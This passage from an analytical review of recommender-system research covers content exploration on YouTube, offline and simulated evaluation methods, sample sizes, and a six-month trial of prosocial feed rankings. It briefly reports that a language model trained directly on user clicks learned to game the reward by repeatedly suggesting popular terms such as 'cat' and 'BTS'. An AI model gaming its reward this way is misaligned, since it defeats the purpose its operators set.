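| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

About 50% more videos became successful, including some very big hits. The gap in early successes also widened over time, because creators in the exploration group started to make more videos that found an audience.

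To test whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue, the researchers hid a random part of it from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further the more videos were hidden and the longer the test lasted. "Satisfied" depends on predicted survey answers, so the measure isn't based only on time spent.

Su and colleagues conclude that exploration increases satisfaction in the long run. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because hiding videos at random removes established favourites as well as obscure videos, and people may miss a favourite more than they would value a discovery. The researchers expect the benefit to level off eventually.

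Dividing the catalogue may also affect the results, because people given a small part of it may respond to exploration differently from people who can see all of it. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which some viewers had access to new posts from far fewer creators. Brief views of new posts fell by only 1.2%, but the number watched to the end fell by 19%, presumably because the system had less choice and found fewer posts that suited each viewer.

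### Picking an interest before picking a video

A platform can also group its content by topic and deliberately choose from groups that the user rarely visits. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, tested a simple version with films. The system sorts films into clusters by their descriptions and treats the three that appear most often in a person's recent history as familiar. It then divides up the list:

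places for unfamiliar clusters = α × length of the list, rounded down

By default α is two thirds, so a list of ten has six exploratory films. Users can change this share, which is easier than writing a request, but they can set only how much to explore, not in which direction.

The table shows results for lists of ten films and histories of 50. Collaborative filtering, the standard method used for comparison, recommends what people with similar tastes liked. NDCG is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for correct films near the top of the list. The hit rate is the share of lists with at least one correct film.

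| Method | Similarity within the list | Unexpectedness | NDCG | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Bianchi's method, exploration off | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 3% |
| Bianchi's method, exploration on | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 2% |

Exploration made the lists more varied, but hardly any contained a film the person was known to like. The test misses new films the person would have liked, because a film counted as correct only if the person had already rated it highly. But accuracy was just as low with exploration switched off, so exploration isn't the main cause. The system picks films at random within each cluster, even though a person who likes comedies doesn't like every comedy.

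Google's researchers avoid this problem by using a language model only to choose the cluster. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divides short videos into 761 clusters. Given two clusters that a user has watched, the model proposes a third. In one example, the two were about buses and tropical fruit, and the third was about sharks and diving. The platform's usual recommender then picks videos for that user from the new cluster.

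Google trained a large model on 7,610 cases in which real users had moved on to a new interest, ten for each interest cluster. Without this balancing, a few popular clusters dominated the model's suggestions. Google then ran the model on all 579,121 possible pairs of clusters and stored the results in a table, to avoid running it every time someone opens the app.

In live tests, the method showed people more videos from clusters they had never interacted with than any of Google's existing methods did. Positive feedback was about as high as for systems that don't try to explore. Watch time and the number of active users increased. Together with Bianchi's results, this suggests that people respond much better to unfamiliar topics when the system still chooses carefully within them.

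### What happens when exploration learns from clicks

Some of the language model's suggestions had no logical connection to what the user liked. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two attempts to fix this. They first trained the model directly on user feedback, and it collapsed. It learned that words such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys" earned high rewards and kept suggesting them, which led people to the most popular content when the system was meant to lead them away from it. The share of answers in the correct format also fell from over 99% to 2%.

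The version that Google deployed uses separate models for the two jobs. One proposes five times as many new clusters as the platform needs. The other picks the best ones, having been trained on users' responses to earlier suggestions, such as watching, liking or skipping. People watched more of the recommended videos to the end, and the suggestions became only slightly less novel.

Google has since had a language model describe interests in free text instead of choosing them from a fixed set. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model summarised each person's existing interests and suggested new, related ones. In a test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%.

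The platform's ranking system gave videos from the newly suggested interests 41% fewer impressions than videos from the existing ones, but people who saw the new videos were 13.6% more likely to watch them. The researchers infer that the ranking system undervalues novel videos. Alternatively, it may have shown only the most promising ones, in which case people might have been less likely to watch the videos it held back. Showing people a random sample of those would settle the question.

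Most deployed exploration systems still learn from engagement, and companies justify them mainly by retention. The systems described here learn from finished videos, clicks and likes, and YouTube even infers whether people want to explore from what they watch. Google did survey thousands of users about the interests its model had described, and 71% strongly wanted more videos on them, but the questions covered only existing interests, not the new ones.

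Other companies report similar results. On Kuaishou, *ConAlign* (2026) tested a way to recover interests that the usual training suppresses. *NEXT* (2026) describes a model that suggests follow-up videos on a platform with about 100 million users. The YouTube figures below come from another test, which varied the mixture by channel.

| Test | Variety | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Soldo and colleagues | Videos watched from new channels +0.56% | Daily users +0.05% |
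| Wang, Huang and colleagues | Topics people engaged with +0.04% | Watch time +0.04%, active users +0.03% |
| *ConAlign* | Active interests per user +0.097% | Daily users +0.069% |
| *NEXT* | Different videos shown +0.51% | Watch time +0.53% |

All of these changes are small. If the average Kuaishou user had 20 active interests, a rise of 0.097% would mean one new interest for about one user in 50. Companies are also more likely to publish tests that worked. Still, variety and use of the platform rose together in every case, so a little exploration doesn't seem to hurt a platform.

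### How much novelty do people want?

As YouTube increased the strength of its method, diversity and novelty kept rising and relevance kept falling. The number of daily users peaked near the middle of the range, at a mild setting of 0.02. People seem to want somewhat more variety than the standard ranking gives them, but beyond a certain point they come back less often. This result is an average across billions of users, and the setting that is best for retention may not be the one people would choose for themselves.

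People also say they want novelty only if the suggestion still fits. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) surveyed 964 people about a tool that suggests quotations to writers. They preferred the less familiar quotation when two fitted equally well, but they wouldn't accept a much worse fit to get it. Choosing a quotation is more deliberate than scrolling, so people may want more or less novelty in a feed.

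Variety can also make people watch for less time. In an experiment described in *WatchLens* (2026), some people got more videos from the category they were watching, while others got an even mix from five categories. Those who got the mix watched for less time and went back to the main feed more often, but they were no more likely to leave the platform.

A company that judges by session length would choose similar recommendations. But longer sessions may only mean that people find it harder to stop, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Someone who goes back to the main feed may be bored or deliberately choosing what to watch next. The even mix was also a crude form of variety because it ignored people's tastes.

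Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, try to find the limit for each person. They call a user saturated when more exploration no longer makes recommendations more useful:

change in usefulness ÷ change in exploration ≤ 0

One study ran four standard recommenders on old records of film ratings and music listening, and grouped the resulting lists by how varied they were. A list counted as useful if it contained the item the person chose next. For one recommender, usefulness on the music data fell steadily as variety increased. For another, it rose at first and then levelled off. Usefulness levelled off earlier for people with short histories than for people with long ones.

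The idea of a personal limit is sensible, but this method can't show that anyone got tired of novelty, because the users never saw the lists. More varied lists may have gone to people whose tastes are hard to predict. The result for short histories is also doubtful, because people with few recorded choices were more likely to have no list containing the next item at two successive levels of variety. Usefulness then didn't improve between those levels, so the person counted as saturated.

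Bianchi's study found a similar pattern, but its evidence is no stronger. A language model simulated 300 film watchers and chose between lists with and without exploration. With histories of 50 films, it chose the list with exploration in 73% of cases when lists had five films and 61% when they had ten. With histories of ten films, the figures were 48% and 38%. The study had no human participants, and both lists consisted of nearly random picks.

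In Google's live tests, different methods benefited different users. When the language model described interests in free text, most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from casual users, perhaps because a model with general knowledge can work from little data. When a second model, trained mostly on active users' feedback, selected the suggestions, active users took up more new interests than others did. So the right amount of exploration for a person may depend on how well the system can guess what they would like, as well as on how adventurous they are.

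### Who gains from exploration?

New creators gain most clearly. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, about 50% more videos succeeded after their early help ended, while in most tests the number of satisfied users changed by fractions of a percent. But people have limited time, so some of the new creators' audience presumably comes from established ones. *The Price of Isolation* found a small shift in the other direction, with viewers finishing 0.5% more of the established posts when they had fewer new ones to choose from.

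Su and colleagues take popularity as a sign of quality, because the videos that exploration discovered had about the same distribution of popularity as other successful videos. But popular videos aren't always good, and by this measure a new account that posts popular insults would count as a good discovery. A platform that reserves places for new videos therefore needs spam and toxicity checks that work before a video has a track record.

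The platform gains information about its videos, a larger stock to recommend and creators with a reason to keep posting. It can also spread the burden of testing thinly across viewers. Each new video needs some early viewers, and if it is bad, they waste a little time so that the system can learn not to recommend it to others. Those viewers get nothing directly in return, although they benefit when other people test videos for them.

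The average gain across users is small, but one person in a thousand might discover a hobby that lasts for years while everyone else notices nothing. Counting repeat visits to a new channel, as YouTube does, could help find such cases, but a repeat visit is another engagement signal. A platform could also ask people a few months later whether they are glad they came across the topic.

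## How can an alternative be compared fairly with an engagement-ranked feed?

Researchers rarely ask people months later whether they are glad a feed showed them something new, because clicks and time spent are much easier to measure. No test measures everything, so an alternative can do well in one and badly in another.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past data | How a new ranking would order items that people have already reacted to | Reactions to items the old feed never showed |
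| Simulation | What might happen if everyone switched | Whatever the simulated users get wrong |
| Mock feed | How one controlled change affects immediate choices and feelings | Real friends, audiences and habits |
| Browser extension | Effects on real feeds, without the platform's help | Phone use, and people who won't install one |
| Platform A/B test | Small changes in the behaviour of millions of users | Slow effects, and effects that need everyone to switch |
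| Long holdout | Effects that take months to appear | How creators and friends would act if everyone switched |

In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) rated methods like these on nine properties. They judged that the more realistic methods gave researchers less control and were harder to reproduce.

### Why past data favour the old feed

In a replay, researchers take records of what a feed showed people and what they liked, let a new system rank the items, and check whether it puts the liked ones near the top. This costs little and puts no users at risk, but people could like only what the old feed showed them.

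Suppose the old feed showed someone five posts, including the friend's photo and the insulting political post, and the person liked two of the five. An alternative proposes this list:

| New list | Did the old feed show it? | Would the person like it? | Result in a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | Yes | Yes | Hit |
| Woodworking video | No | Yes | Miss |
| Polite post about a tax vote | No | Yes | Miss |
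| Pottery video | No | No | Miss |
| Insulting political post | Yes | No | Miss |

The old list scores 40% and the new one 20%, although the person would have liked 60% of the new list. This underestimate grows as a system recommends more unfamiliar items.

Inverse propensity weighting, which TikTok uses to correct for who answers its surveys, can also correct for what a feed showed. The platform has to choose some items at random and record the probability of each choice. It then calculates:

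estimated value = average of (reaction × new chance of showing the item ÷ old chance of showing it)

Suppose a platform fills the top place in 1,000 sessions at random, with a 90% chance of the friend's photo and a 10% chance of the woodworking video. The photo gets 270 likes from 900 showings, and the video gets 40 from 100. To estimate the value of always showing the video, the platform counts each of the video's likes ten times. This gives 400 likes per 1,000 sessions. Always showing the photo would give 300.

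Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If the video had a 1% chance of being shown, it might have been shown ten times and received four likes, each counting 100 times. One more like would raise the estimate from 400 to 500. If the platform had never shown the video, there would be no likes to reweight.

Netflix uses this method to choose artwork for its titles. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* that a small share of traffic gets pictures drawn at random with known probabilities. Two new models did better than the old ones on some kinds of artwork in this offline test, but they made no clear difference in live tests.

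Feeds are harder to evaluate this way than artwork. X's 1,700 candidates allow about 14 quadrillion five-item lists, so any particular list has almost no chance of appearing in the records. Researchers can weight single items instead, but they must then assume that an item's neighbours don't affect how people react to it. Many companies also lack the probabilities. In advertising systems with several stages, they are typically neither recorded nor well defined, according to *Beyond IPS* (2026).

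### Simulated users and mock feeds

Researchers can test a feed on simulated users. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o-mini simulate 13,835 Twitter users. Each simulated user read 20 feeds of 40 real tweets and decided what to like, repost or comment on and whom to follow. The researchers then replaced some tweets with posts from reliable news outlets.

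| Feed | Actions on news per feed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added at random places | 0.227 |
| Four news posts added at random places | 0.363 |
| Two news posts added at the top | 1.618 |

The researchers checked part of this against an experiment with real YouTube users. For each extra percentage point of news in those users' recommendations, the share of news in what they watched rose by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the share of news in all actions rose by 1.33 points per extra point when the researchers added two posts and by 1.11 when they added four. The match is encouraging, although watching a video is a different action from liking a tweet.

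No comparable human experiment tested the largest effect, which came from moving news to the top. In the unchanged feed, the simulated users took 70% of their actions on the first three posts. People also favour the top of a page, but a language model processes the whole feed as one long text and may neglect the middle. Position may therefore matter for real users too, but the size of its effect could be very different from the simulated one.

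A tougher check is whether simulated users can predict the results of past tests. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes such a check on 55 past experiments from a food recommendation platform, with one simulated user for each real one and only information from before each test. In the same paper, a language model also judged whether the simulated users seemed human. This is much weaker evidence, because a simulated user can seem human and still make the wrong choices.

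Mock feeds have real participants, and researchers can control every post they see. But *Outer Limits* (2026) points out that a like in a mock feed doesn't reach anyone's friends and can't damage anyone's reputation. Someone might share an insult when only a researcher will see it but not when colleagues will, and someone else might share it only because friends would approve.

### Experiments on real feeds

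A browser extension, like the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, changes the feed people already use. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to building one. However, the platform still supplies most of the posts and keeps learning from how participants use the altered feed.

Keeping participants is also difficult. In the six-month trial reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 17,095 people installed an extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout makes any effect harder to detect. It can also bias the result if the feeds drive away different kinds of people, so researchers have to check who left each group.

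On Bluesky, researchers can offer their own custom feed, which lets them choose the candidate posts as well as the order. The results still apply mainly to Bluesky users.

Companies can run much larger tests, but the two groups being compared often aren't fully separate. Suppose one group gets more woodworking videos and the ranking model learns who enjoys them. If both groups share the training data, the comparison group's recommendations improve too, and the test understates the benefit of the change.

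*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in an experiment that boosted recent content in some countries. People in the comparison countries engaged more with the boosted content if their country's viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries.

A company can train each version only on its own group's data, but both models then have less to learn from, which most harms a version tested on 1% of users. It can also assign similar users to the same version, so that less of what the model learns about one group is useful for the other. Dividing the videos between the groups as well, as Su and colleagues did, further reduces what carries over.

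### What to measure together

No single outcome is enough to judge a feed.

| Outcome | What it can't show on its own |
|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether people wanted to stay |
| Retention | How much each visit was worth to them |
| Ratings of single posts | Whether they regret the whole session |
| Reported bad experiences | What they enjoyed or learned |
| Attitudes, such as polarization | Whether they would keep using the feed |
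| Creators' behaviour | Whether readers are better off |

Measuring more outcomes increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks significant when nothing has changed. Researchers should therefore name their main outcomes in advance and adjust for the number of comparisons.

Bad experiences are often easier to change than general attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that Meta has regularly asked users whether they saw bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in well-being between users who got the change and those held out of it for six months.

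Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being, life satisfaction or polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Small effects are expected because well-being also depends on health, money, work and family, and a new ranking changes only part of what someone sees in one app. A small average effect can also include a larger effect on a few people. If a feed improved the well-being of 10% of users by 0.3 SD and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.03 SD.

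### How many people a test needs

For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

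Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask the same question before the experiment, because they can then adjust for differences that already existed between participants. If the answers before and after have a correlation of *r*, this adjustment multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − r².

| Effect (SD) | People per group, final survey only | People per group, with a baseline survey (r = 0.8) |
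|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,280 |

These are the people who finish. If only 40% answer the last survey, researchers have to recruit two and a half times as many.

Another option is to compare each person's change from before to after, which multiplies the number of people needed by 2 × (1 − r). At a correlation r of 0.8 this is almost as good, but below 0.5 it requires more people than ignoring the baseline would.

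People's opinions of a feed are much easier to study than their politics. Popowski and colleagues planned for 200 people per group to compare preferences between feeds with 90% power. By contrast, one of the experiments on X by Piccardi and colleagues had 727 people. If split evenly between two groups, without a baseline measurement, a sample of that size could reliably detect an effect of about 0.21 SD, so a finding of "no significant effect" wouldn't rule out a smaller one.

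### When everyone else stays on the old feed

Even a test with millions of people may mispredict the effects of a full launch. If 1% of users get a feed that demotes insults, creators have little reason to stop writing them. The participants' friends still see the insults, reply to them and repost them. A long holdout has the same problem in reverse, because people kept on a chronological feed still read posts that creators wrote for an engagement-ranked feed.

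Zheng and Zhao (2025) argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that small tests tend to favour the existing system. At Roblox, a gaming platform, a new thumbnail format made no clear difference in tests but seemed to help after launch, perhaps because creators had redesigned their images for it. Changes to ranking weights also appeared to help more after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other things may have changed between the tests and the launches. They suggest giving the new system to more users in stages, up to half, to see whether its effect grows.

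The bias can also go the other way. Creators might learn to fool a new quality signal only once it affects most of their audience, so a small test would make the signal look better than it is.

Tests on creators can also overstate an effect, because creators compete for viewers' limited time. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) describes this problem at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Suppose 100 creators share 1,000 hours of viewing, and a platform boosts half of them. The boosted creators get 600 hours and the others 400, so the boost seems to increase viewing by 50%. If the platform boosted all 100, they would still share the same 1,000 hours.

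### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

A ranking model can also keep using what it learned during a temporary change after the change ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users. The paper came out in June 2026, but the experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022.

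The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 from a comparison group. About 18% of the users in the bonus group received one of the videos, compared with 2% in the comparison group.

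| Measure | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% over eight weeks |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% over six weeks, then no clear effect |

These averages include everyone assigned to the campaign, most of whom never got the reminder, a single video of less than 30 seconds. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign among people who received the reminder because of the bonus.

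Luo and colleagues think the app had been showing some people too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders prompted new reactions, the model learned from them, and the feed became more engaging. In the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the change in ranking didn't affect, did not increase.

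Random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers couldn't inspect the model, and people who stay up later may see more of whatever the app usually shows at night, which could shift the mix of videos without the model learning anything new about celebrities. Celebrity content rose by only 0.6% after the campaign.

If the explanation is right, the comparison group's feed may have changed too, because both groups helped train the same model. The true effect would then be larger than the estimate. A company that counted only how many people saw the reminders could have called the campaign a success. To catch such effects, it would have to keep measuring after a change ends, and track what the model recommends as well as what people do.

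### Separating what people see from how they respond

Pisani and colleagues also used their simulation of Italian Twitter to compare a chronological feed with attempts to change how people respond to posts. Their Exposure-Engagement model, published in October 2026, calculates how often a user will retweet a politician or news outlet in a month:

expected retweets = posts viewed × share from that account × chance of retweeting a post once seen

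If someone views 200 posts, 10% of them from one newspaper, and has a 5% chance of retweeting each of those, the model predicts one retweet. The researchers had no record of what people saw, so they estimated all three quantities from each account's posts and the previous month's retweets:

posts viewed = a × last month's retweets + b

share from an account ∝ (its posts)^γ × (interest among similar users)

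chance of retweeting = (last month's retweets of the account ÷ its posts that month)^δ

Two more parameters, α and β, control how the model calculates interest among similar users. The researchers fitted all six parameters separately for each of 55 months between 2018 and 2022, using a very active group of about 7,400 to 9,400 users and 75 to 90 accounts. In 54 of those months, the model described people's retweets better than assuming they would repeat the previous month's. The exception was March 2020, when Italy went into its first Covid lockdown.

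The simulated and real figures were also correlated, at 0.86 for retweets per user, 0.85 for how widely people spread their attention and 0.61 for segregation, which is high when groups of accounts have largely separate audiences.

Separating the stages lets researchers change one without the other. A chronological feed changes what people see, while a reminder to think about accuracy or a video warning about manipulation changes how likely they are to retweet an untrustworthy source. The table shows the average effect of each change when every user gets it.

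| Change | Retweets per user per month | Spread of attention (0–1) | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Warning videos | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Accuracy reminders | −0.3 | −0.0002 | About 0 |
| Ranking with α and γ halved | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

A chronological feed increases spread by as much as if each user paid attention to about one more account. When only a random 10% of users switched, segregation still fell in 86% of the simulated runs. The warnings and reminders had less effect on the structure of the debate, but they applied only to untrustworthy sources, whereas the ranking changes applied to every account.

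The model can match real retweets and still be wrong about exposure. A user who views 100 posts with a 10% chance of retweeting each is expected to retweet 10, as is a user who views 200 with a 5% chance, but a new feed could affect the two cases differently. The model also keeps every account's posting fixed, so it leaves out how politicians and newspapers would adapt to a new ranking. A platform that recorded which posts each user saw could at least check the exposure estimates directly.

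## What happened when five alternative rankings ran for six months?

Most of the experiments so far changed one feed in one way. Stray and colleagues tested five rankings at once on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a contest for new ranking algorithms. Academic judges picked eight finalists from 21 entries. One finalist would have warned people against scrolling further whenever their feed ran out of good posts. The team could afford to test only three of the entries, and added two rankings of its own that used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw. The project cost almost a million dollars, according to its *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*.

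Like Piccardi and colleagues, the researchers altered feeds with a browser extension, which participants installed in Chrome on a desktop or laptop computer. The extension sent the first batch of posts the platform had chosen, usually about 50, to the researchers' server. The control group's posts were also sent to the server but returned unchanged, so that everyone had a similar delay. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. For about the first two weeks, everyone kept their normal feed, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person.

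### What each ranking changed

| Ranking | People | Change to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,729 | None |
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Sorted posts and comments by constructive traits |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same, but subtracted points for hostile traits |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced the most political 20% of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes |
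| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties should like |
| Add News | 1,444 | Added news posts, up to 15% of what a person saw each day |

These groups add up to 9,709 people, but Stray and colleagues report a sample of 9,386. The larger number seems to include 323 people who kept the extension for a week but never completed the first survey. The researchers could still measure how long those people spent on each site.

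Uprank Bridging gives each post the average of its scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team dropped a seventh trait, nuance, because the classifier mostly picked up on length. The other Jigsaw ranking uses:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. "Toxicity" includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

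Suppose an angry post about a hospital bill tells a moving personal story and scores 0.50 for bridging, while the polite explanation of a tax vote scores 0.45. Uprank Bridging would rank the angry post first. If the angry post also scored 0.4 for persuasion and 0.3 for toxicity, the second formula would lower its score to 0.15. The polite post, with 0.1 for persuasion and 0 for toxicity, would score 0.40 and rank first instead.

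Neither formula includes predicted engagement. The platform's ranking still determined which 50 posts were in the batch, but it had little influence on their order. On average, a post moved about 15 places, or 30% of the length of the list, compared with about 33% if the list had been shuffled at random.

The three contest entries mostly kept the platform's order but changed which posts were in the feed. Challenging Stereotypes looked for posts such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used people's survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse.

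Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to the bridging formulas that compare approval from opposing groups, but it used estimates from GPT-4o-mini instead of votes from Republicans and Democrats. The model scored, from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging the average member of each party would find a post. A post needed at least 3 for both parties, and the system favoured posts whose lower score was high. The researchers didn't systematically check these estimates.

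Add News drew on 95 outlets that two rating services considered reliable. It gave half the weight to moderate sources and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. It matched the news to topics already in the person's feed and removed nothing.

### A small fall in polarization

The researchers decided in advance to combine the five rankings for their main results. They measured affective polarization with an index of how warmly people felt towards each party and how comfortable they were having friends in each. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051.

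On average, people felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other one, on a 100-point scale. This gap narrowed by about 1.5 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found when they demoted hostile posts on X. But the 2.1 points measure only the change in warmth towards the other party. In the new study, roughly half of the improvement in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so they may have warmed to the other party by less than a point. Neither half is statistically significant on its own.

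An index of user experience got worse by 0.038 SD, slightly more than polarization improved. The index combines questions about whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something bad for the world. The alternative rankings had no significant effects on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.062 SD.

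Of ten planned outcomes, Stray and colleagues count three as significant: polarization, user experience and time spent. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. The decline in user experience would still be significant, but the fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 2%, wouldn't. So the trial gives some evidence that these rankings reduced polarization, and stronger evidence that they made the feeds slightly worse to use.

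### Can the trial pick a winner?

An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |

Raising bridging posts while lowering toxic ones looks like the best combination, because it reduced polarization without significantly worsening user experience. It also raised trust by about 0.1 SD. Add News reduced polarization about as much but worsened user experience the most.

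These differences could easily be due to chance. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project had aimed for about 1,500 people per ranking, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones made the test more precise than that, but the effects were also much smaller than 0.1 SD. If all five rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, each would have had about a one-in-three chance of a significant result, so two significant results out of five is roughly what one would expect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team accepts in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it can't tell the rankings apart.

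A later entry in the Prosocial Design Network's library of design ideas, *Upranking Civility*, calls the evidence for raising civil posts "a single null result" and suggests that this may not work without also lowering hostile ones. That is possible, but the confidence interval for Uprank Bridging, which runs from a fall of about 0.05 SD to a rise of 0.02 SD, includes the result for the version that also lowered toxic posts. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that the two versions had different effects.

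Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, though it was originally designed to. Across all five rankings, knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among participants who weren't Democrats. The researchers measured knowledge by asking participants which of five recent headlines were true, and someone could learn a good deal from a news post without being able to answer this question.

### Did engagement hold up?

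The paper's full title ends with "without sacrificing engagement". The reported effects on active time were −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These are larger than they look because the average participant spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit while the extension was recording. The next table shows the results as percentages of average time, again with asterisks for significance at the 5% level.

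| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −6% | +5% | −11% | −3% |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −7%* | +16%* | −12%* | −1% |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −8%* | +12%* | −8% | +1% |
| Diverse Approval | +1% | −17%* | +1% | −4%* |
| Add News | −7%* | +6% | −2% | 0% |
| Reported combined effect | −7%* | +11%* | −11%* | −2% |

For some reason, the changes in minutes on the three sites don't add up to the reported totals.

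The reported combined effects also seem to reflect only two of the five rankings, since they match the results for the two Jigsaw rankings almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of all five would be about −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X, less than half the reported gain on X. A likely explanation is that the statistical model compares people only with others who had the same start date. Most of the control group had the same start date as the Jigsaw rankings, a month before the other three, so the model had almost nobody to compare with users of those three.

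*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), registered before any of the rankings started, names total time across all three platforms as the main measure of time spent. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The confidence interval runs from a loss of almost 5% to a gain of 0.3%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss that a platform would care about.

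Other figures support the title better. The total number of likes, shares, comments and other recorded actions didn't fall significantly, and on X it rose by about 20%. The 7% loss on Facebook is also much smaller than the 20% loss Guess and colleagues found when they moved people to a chronological feed. However, extra time spent on X does little for Facebook or Reddit.

The result also depends on who took part. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Total time barely changed among them, but it fell by 0.69 minutes a day, or about 8%, among everyone else. If those estimates are right, total time would have fallen by about 4% in a sample split evenly between the two groups. The difference between the groups is significant only at the 10% level, so it may be partly chance.

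Nobody knows why X gained while Facebook and Reddit lost. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume a platform has found the best available trade-off between its own interests and society's. That seems right, but the gain on X may not have come from bridging. The Jigsaw rankings moved posts almost as much as a random shuffle would, and the trial had no group with a shuffled feed for comparison. Perhaps some people on X stay longer when the most engaging posts aren't all at the top. But that wouldn't explain the gain from Challenging Stereotypes, which kept the order and replaced a fifth of the posts.

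The Diverse Approval result is some evidence against the claim that bridging needn't conflict with a platform's business. It was the only ranking that significantly reduced total time, and it had the smallest effect on polarization. Its replacement posts came from a common pool of news outlets, politicians and civic groups and were not personalised, so people may have found them dull.

### Why people may have liked these feeds less

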